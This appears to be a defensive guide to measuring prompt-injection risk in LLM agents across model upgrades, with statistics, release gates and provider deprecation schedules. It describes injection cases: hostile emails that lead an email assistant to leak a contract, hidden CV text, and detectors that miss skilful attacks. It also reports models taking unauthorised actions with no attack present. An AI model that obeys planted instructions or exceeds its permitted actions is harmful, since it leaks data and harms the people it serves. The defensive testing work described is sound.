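With the stand-in, the team has to vary the tool call instead of the planted text. Aljumaily and colleagues compared a simple set of checks on tool arguments with a stricter one. The two did about equally well when real models faced fixed attacks. With the smaller model, 10% of attacks succeeded against the simple checks and 9% against the stricter ones. With the larger model, the rates were 21% and 22%. The researchers then ran 33 harmful variations of the calls through both sets of checks. The simple checks let 18 through and the stricter ones 6. In a simulation where the attacker could try such variations, the attacker succeeded in 85% of campaigns against the simple checks and 31% against the stricter ones.

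A team also needs to test the same configurations on harmless tasks, because an agent that does nothing won't leak a contract even if nothing protects it. Shaw first gave each model ten simple tasks that required a tool. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed to produce a valid tool call for any of them, so he described its security as unmeasurable. In the email contest, almost no attacks worked on Microsoft's Phi-3 when it used Spotlighting with a long inbox. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect the model couldn't process the complicated formatting.

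A team can run existing benchmarks this way. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* has a setting that removes the injections and leaves the ordinary tasks, and *INFUSE* runs each task with and without an attack. Harmless tasks are most useful when they come close to what the safeguards forbid. For example, *TACT-Bench* pairs an attempt to redirect a refund with legitimate requests for refunds and store credit. For the email assistant, a comparable harmless task would be sending a contract to a real customer.

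Safeguards can help or hinder ordinary work. In Aljumaily and colleagues' test, the smaller model completed 50% of its harmless tasks with no safeguards. Adding Spotlighting and a detector lowered this to 37%, while the rules tied to the user's task raised it to 71%. The model had often taken unauthorised actions even without an attack, and the rules stopped those too. The larger model completed 99% or 100% of its harmless tasks in all three set-ups.

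### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two companies have email assistants that are identical except for one safeguard. Application A warns the model not to act on instructions in emails, but the warning doesn't work. Application B has no warning, but its mail tool can send only to company addresses. Each company runs 300 tests with the old model, 300 with the new one and 300 with the stand-in. Each test with a real model uses a different hostile email.

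| Model | A: contract reached the outsider | B: model tried to send it | B: contract reached the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) | 0 |
| New model | 90 (30%) | 90 (30%) | 0 |
| Obedient stand-in | 300 (100%) | 300 (100%) | 0 |

With the old model, the results for A and B are almost the same. If the two applications were equally safe and had three breaches between them, all three would happen in the same application a quarter of the time by chance, so the breaches alone don't show that B is safer. B's log is better evidence because it records three attempts to send the contract, each blocked by the mail tool.

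A's breach rate rose from 1% to 30% when only the model changed, so the old model had been protecting the application. With the new model, A has 90 breaches and B has none, a difference far too large to be chance. The two applications differ only in the recipient rule, so the rule must account for it.

The stand-in's result in A shows that nothing outside the model stops this call. The stand-in would ignore any warning, so its result can't show whether A's warning is useless. The evidence that it is useless is that the real models tried to send the contract just as often in A, with the warning, as in B, without it. If the companies' applications differed in other ways, A's team would have to remove the warning from its own application and run the test again.

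In B, the stand-in shows that the mail tool refuses this call whichever model writes it. But if all 300 runs send the same call, they add little to a single run, because ordinary code gives the same answer to the same input. The team would learn more by trying every field that accepts a recipient, then the file-sharing tool, then any other way the assistant can send something out, since a result of zero for the mail tool doesn't cover those.

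### How many runs are enough?

If the breach rate is 1%, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one breach in 100 independent runs and a 95% chance in 300. A team that does 100 runs will therefore miss a 1% failure more than a third of the time.

The same formula gives an upper bound when a test finds no breaches. The bound is the breach rate p at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

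(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If there are no breaches in 300 runs, the rate is probably below 1%, and if there are none in 3,000, it is probably below 0.1%. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

The bound of about 0.2% given earlier for Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode on is too low, because repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent. The 1,290 attempts covered 129 scenarios, ten for each. If all ten attempts at a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 129 runs and the bound would be 2.3%.

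The truth lies between those extremes, and a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent runs:

equivalent runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here, m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ measures how alike those attempts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With safeguards off, Opus 5 had about 48 breaches in 11 scenarios. Even if those breaches were spread as evenly as possible across the 11 scenarios, ρ would be about 0.36, and the 1,290 attempts would be equivalent to only about 300 independent ones. If attempts with auto mode on are equally alike, the upper bound is about 1%.

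Adding new scenarios is therefore usually more useful than repeating attempts. Suppose an attack always works in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. With 300 runs, a test of 30 scenarios with ten attempts at each has a 26% chance of including a vulnerable scenario, while a test of 300 scenarios with one attempt at each has a 95% chance. Extra attempts are still useful for finding attacks that work only occasionally.

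In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests, 12 of 156 attacks (7.7%) on the larger model succeeded with rules tied to the user's task in place. All 12 were on one of the 13 tasks, where every attack succeeded. Treating the runs as independent gives a plausible range of 4–13%. When the researchers also allowed for which tasks happened to be in the test, the range widened to 0–23%.

Small differences between two rates are often noise. In one pair of results from the Opus 5 computer-use test, attacks succeeded 0.39% of the time without Anthropic's probes and 0.43% with them. The difference was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic says can't be distinguished from noise. Tests on harmless tasks have the same problem. Shaw reports that a safeguard doubled Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate on harmless tasks from 8.3% to 16.7%, but there were only 12 tasks, so failures rose from one to two.

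To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, a team needs roughly this many independent runs for each model:

n ≈ 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 760 runs per model, while detecting a rise from 1% to 30%, as in the worked example, takes only a few dozen.

If both models face the same scenarios, the team can also compare them scenario by scenario with McNemar's test, which *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) uses to compare agents with and without enforced rules. The test ignores scenarios in which both models had the same result. If the upgrade made no difference, each remaining scenario would be as likely to get worse as to get better. If ten scenarios get worse and none gets better, a split that uneven would happen by chance only 0.2% of the time, so the new model is almost certainly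 less resistant. If four get worse and one gets better, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 38% of the time, so the team needs more scenarios before it can blame the upgrade.

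## How far should a release depend on the model's own resistance?

A team has to decide whether its test results are good enough for a release. Some developers think models are becoming resistant enough to provide most of the protection themselves. Others assume that an attacker can always hijack the model, so they rely on enforced rules. The largest providers say they combine the two.

### The case for relying on the model

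The best models now resist most attacks without help. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic has also become more willing to let its coding agent work without supervision. Willison reports that auto mode has been the default in most Claude Code plans since 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Cat Wu of Anthropic told him that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

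Stopping some attacks also takes judgement that a rule can't supply. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which the attacker persuades the victim instead of issuing a crude command. A payment rule can't detect a forged bill, as the attacks on Randori showed, but a model may detect that the supplier's bank details have changed since last month. Strict rules also block legitimate work, as CaMeL's banking results showed.

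Recorded harm from prompt injection is rare so far. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection wouldn't rank among the top ten risks for language-model applications if the ranking were based only on incident counts.

All of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's confidence in auto mode is confidence in a set of safeguards, not in the model alone. Rehberger's targeted attack on auto mode also succeeded in most runs. The security body that compiled the ranking thinks incidents are few partly because companies already work hard to prevent them. Attackers may also have had little reason to try yet, and victims may not notice an attack when, for example, an assistant forwards a contract.

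Rules don't always make an agent less useful. Anthropic points out that strict limits on an agent's access let a developer relax other oversight. For example, its reference container for Claude Code restricts what the agent can reach, so the agent can run unattended without asking for approval of each action.

### The case for enforced rules

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he argues that they can't fully fix a language model. Developers should therefore plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

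He also fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection by adding language models to most of their software before thinking about prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites but few developers had protected them. It took a decade of compromises and data leaks to bring better defaults.

In its Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, the non-profit OWASP (2026) similarly advises developers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. The list of risks ranks prompt injection first for the third year in a row. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third.

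David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from a person, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the company's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them while it reads a stranger's email. The assistant could still do useful work. If a customer asks for a copy of an invoice, the application could let the model fetch only that customer's invoices. But the application would have to verify who sent the email, because attackers can forge a sender's address.

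Each rule also covers only specific risks. OpenAI describes a safeguard that stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL of a page it fetches, but it doesn't ensure that the page is truthful or free of harmful instructions.

David C claims that nobody can rule out prompt injection completely, and a success rate of 0.1% is consistent with that. The two sides disagree about whether a small and uncertain rate is acceptable, which depends on how much harm one successful attack can do.

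### When layers fail together

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all say they use several layers of defence. Gavish writes that Google can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on. Anthropic groups system prompts, classifiers and probes with the model's training, because all of them only make an attack less likely. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* summarises Anthropic's view that even the best defences of this kind aren't enough on their own.

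As with auto mode's two layers, the benefit of a second detector depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If each misses 5% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 0.25% of attacks get past both. Suppose instead that 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are skilful, and that each detector misses 1% of the crude ones and 41% of the skilful ones, which is still 5% overall. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, 1.7% of attacks get past both, almost seven times as many. An attacker who sends only skilful attacks gets past both 17% of the time.

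Layers are more likely to fail independently if they depend on different things. Two detectors trained on the same attacks and reading the same email both depend on the email's wording. A recipient rule fails for other reasons, such as a bug or a customer's mailbox that the attacker has taken over, and rewording the email makes neither more likely.

Layers sometimes stop more attacks together than they would if their failures were independent. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the detectors were best at catching the emails that fooled the model.

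The model's training, the warning in the prompt, Spotlighting and any detector that reads the model's internal activity all depend on the model. An upgrade can therefore weaken several of them at once, so they count as only one layer when a company upgrades the model.

### Two kinds of release gate

A *release gate* is a test that an application must pass before its developer releases it. Mikhalev's example of a typical gate requires a model to resist at least 90% of injections and complete at least 75% of ordinary tasks. Of his six small models, only Ministral and MiniCPM, which each followed a hidden instruction in one of twelve attempts, would pass. Qwen3.5 followed none but would fail because it completed only 13 of 18 ordinary tasks. All six would pass a gate that checks only whether any email reached an outside address.

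The two gates miss different problems:

| What happens in the test | Gate on the model's resistance | Gate on what leaves the system |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys the attacker, and the mail tool refuses the call | Counts as a failure | Passes |
| The recipient rule is broken, but the model never obeys the attacker | Passes | Passes |
| The model obeys the attacker and emails salary records to the wrong colleague | Counts as a failure | Passes |
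| A user asks for a confidential file to go to a private address, and the tool sends it | Passes | Counts as a failure |

Testing with a stand-in model that follows injected instructions would expose the broken rule in the second row. The third row is close to what happened with Granite 4.0 in Mikhalev's test.

A percentage threshold also needs far more than twelve attempts. One failure in twelve still counts as 92% resistance, so a model that follows one injected instruction in five would pass this gate about 27% of the time.

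The score must also come from the kind of work the application does. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) compares two results for Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards. In a coding test, attackers never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. WorkOS attributes the gap to the actions available to the model, though the tasks and attacks probably differed as well.

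A team can use the two measurements for different decisions. If the stand-in gets anything past a rule that should have stopped it, the team shouldn't release the application, whatever the model's resistance score. The list of forbidden results should include harm inside the company, such as deleted records and messages to the wrong colleague. The resistance score is more useful for comparing the old and new models. A sharp fall means the safeguards will have more to stop, so the team should find out why before the release, even if nothing got past them in the test.

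### How much harm one success can do

The right weight for the model's score depends on what a hijacked model could do.

| Application | Worst likely result | What the release should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser without tools | A false or incomplete summary | Mainly the model's resistance, since no simple rule can check whether a summary is true |
| Assistant that drafts emails | A misleading draft, or one that contains private data | The model's resistance, limits on what it can read, and a person who approves the exact text |
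| Agent that sends or pays | A leak or payment that nobody can reverse | Enforced limits on recipients, amounts and accounts, tested with a stand-in |

Suppose each of these applications receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and its model follows 0.2% of them, which means an average of two hijackings a year. Two misleading summaries may be tolerable, but two fraudulent payments could empty an account. If the payment tool enforces a limit of £200 a day and no hijacking lasts longer than a day, the expected loss is at most £400 a year. If an upgrade then raises the follow rate to 5%, the maximum expected loss rises to £10,000, because the limit caps the loss from each hijacking while the number of hijackings still depends on the model.

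A summariser can be dangerous even if it has no tools. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve the application. No data leaves the system and the model calls no tool, but the wrong person may get an interview. A summariser can also leak data through images and links if its interface allows them.

If an agent can't work from a fixed list of recipients, its developer can require a person to approve each message to a new address, or let the agent draft messages without sending them. If neither is practical, the agent's safety depends mainly on the model and detectors. David C would then advise against using a language model for the task unless the company can accept the loss.

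### Changing the model

Zang advises developers to treat a new model as a security change as well as a change in quality. For the email assistant, that means six steps:

1. Pin the model version and record the thinking, effort, filter and fallback settings with it. Some names look fixed but aren't. In May 2026, Google Cloud listed "gemini-2.5-pro" both as a stable version and as an alias that moves automatically to the latest one.
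2. Put one person in charge of the change, and have a security reviewer check any edits to the prompt, tools and safeguards that come with it.
3. Run the attack tests and the harmless tasks on both models, and repeat them with the new prompt if it has changed.
4. Release the new model to a few users first.
5. Keep the old model, prompt, tool definitions and checks together, so that the team can restore them as a set. Restoring only the model would leave it with a prompt written for its successor.
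6. Run the tests again whenever a setting, provider safeguard or fallback model changes.

A small release reveals ordinary faults well. baeke.info (2026), summarising Microsoft's guidance, warns that a replacement model can drop fields from its output or call tools in a different order without raising error rates. The order matters if, for instance, the application withdraws the mail tool only after the model has read an outside message.

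But a small release is unlikely to reveal a loss of resistance to injection. If 5% of users get the new model and the company receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, about four would reach the new model in a month. Even if the model followed 5% of them and no other safeguard stopped those attacks, the chance of a breach that month would be less than one in five. The team therefore has to send its own test attacks through the new version as well.

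The team should also watch for calls that the safeguards refuse. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give early warning of one. Zang suggests switching the agent to a mode without tools if these failures start to rise. The team can do this even when the old model is no longer available.

### How long a pinned version lasts

Pinning gives a team time to test, but providers eventually retire the old model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, while Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released ones. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud, also gives at least 60 days. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates and promises advance notice, but sets no minimum period.

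| Provider | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Two GPT-4o versions: retirement on 31 March 2026 |
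| Google, Gemini API (June 2026) | None stated | Gemini 3 Pro preview: release on 18 November 2025, shutdown on 9 March 2026 |

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half of what it promises for generally available models. A customer on the OpenAI community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI says it can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it doesn't give a reason in this case. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both models. GPT-5.6 Luna did poorly on the Gray Swan benchmark, so a company should test GPT-6 Luna before switching to it.

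A company can also roll back to an old model only until that model is retired. If it replaces Opus 4.5 on 15 January, it will have one week to switch back. The retirement date may differ on Amazon's or Google's cloud, because those companies set their own schedules.

Microsoft's cloud can upgrade an application to a new model automatically. When the two GPT-4o versions retired, Microsoft moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. It had not offered GPT-5.1 as a standard deployment until then, so customers who wanted to test it first had to use another deployment type. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but the application then stops working on the retirement date. For an agent that sends contracts or pays bills, an outage is usually safer than an untested model.

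Notice periods don't cover every case. Microsoft can retire a model early for security reasons, and Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release. A team can prepare by testing a second model before it needs one. A company that runs a public-weight model on its own computers faces no retirement date, but attackers can study the same weights.

### What the provider and the developer each owe

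According to Blockchain News, Anthropic says that defence against prompt injection depends on the choices of every party involved. Only the provider can train a closed model or know when its hidden safeguards change. The developer knows which recipients are legitimate and which tools the task needs, so the developer has to set limits on both.

To judge an upgrade before testing it, a developer would need the provider to publish:

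- results for the old and new models on the same attacks, with provider safeguards off and then on
- success rates per attempt and per scenario, with the number of each, separately for email, browsing, coding and computer use
- whether the attackers could adapt, and whether either model had trained on similar attacks
- how often a fallback model answered, with separate results for those requests
- every default setting that differs between the two models
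- a dated record of changes to provider safeguards, including changes made while the model's name stays the same

Anthropic's system cards already contain much of the first four items for its own models. The record of safeguard changes would help most, because a developer can't tell from outside whether the model or a hidden filter has changed. Providers worried that the record would also help attackers could publish the date of each change and the products it affects, without describing what the filter now catches. Developers would still know when to rerun their tests.
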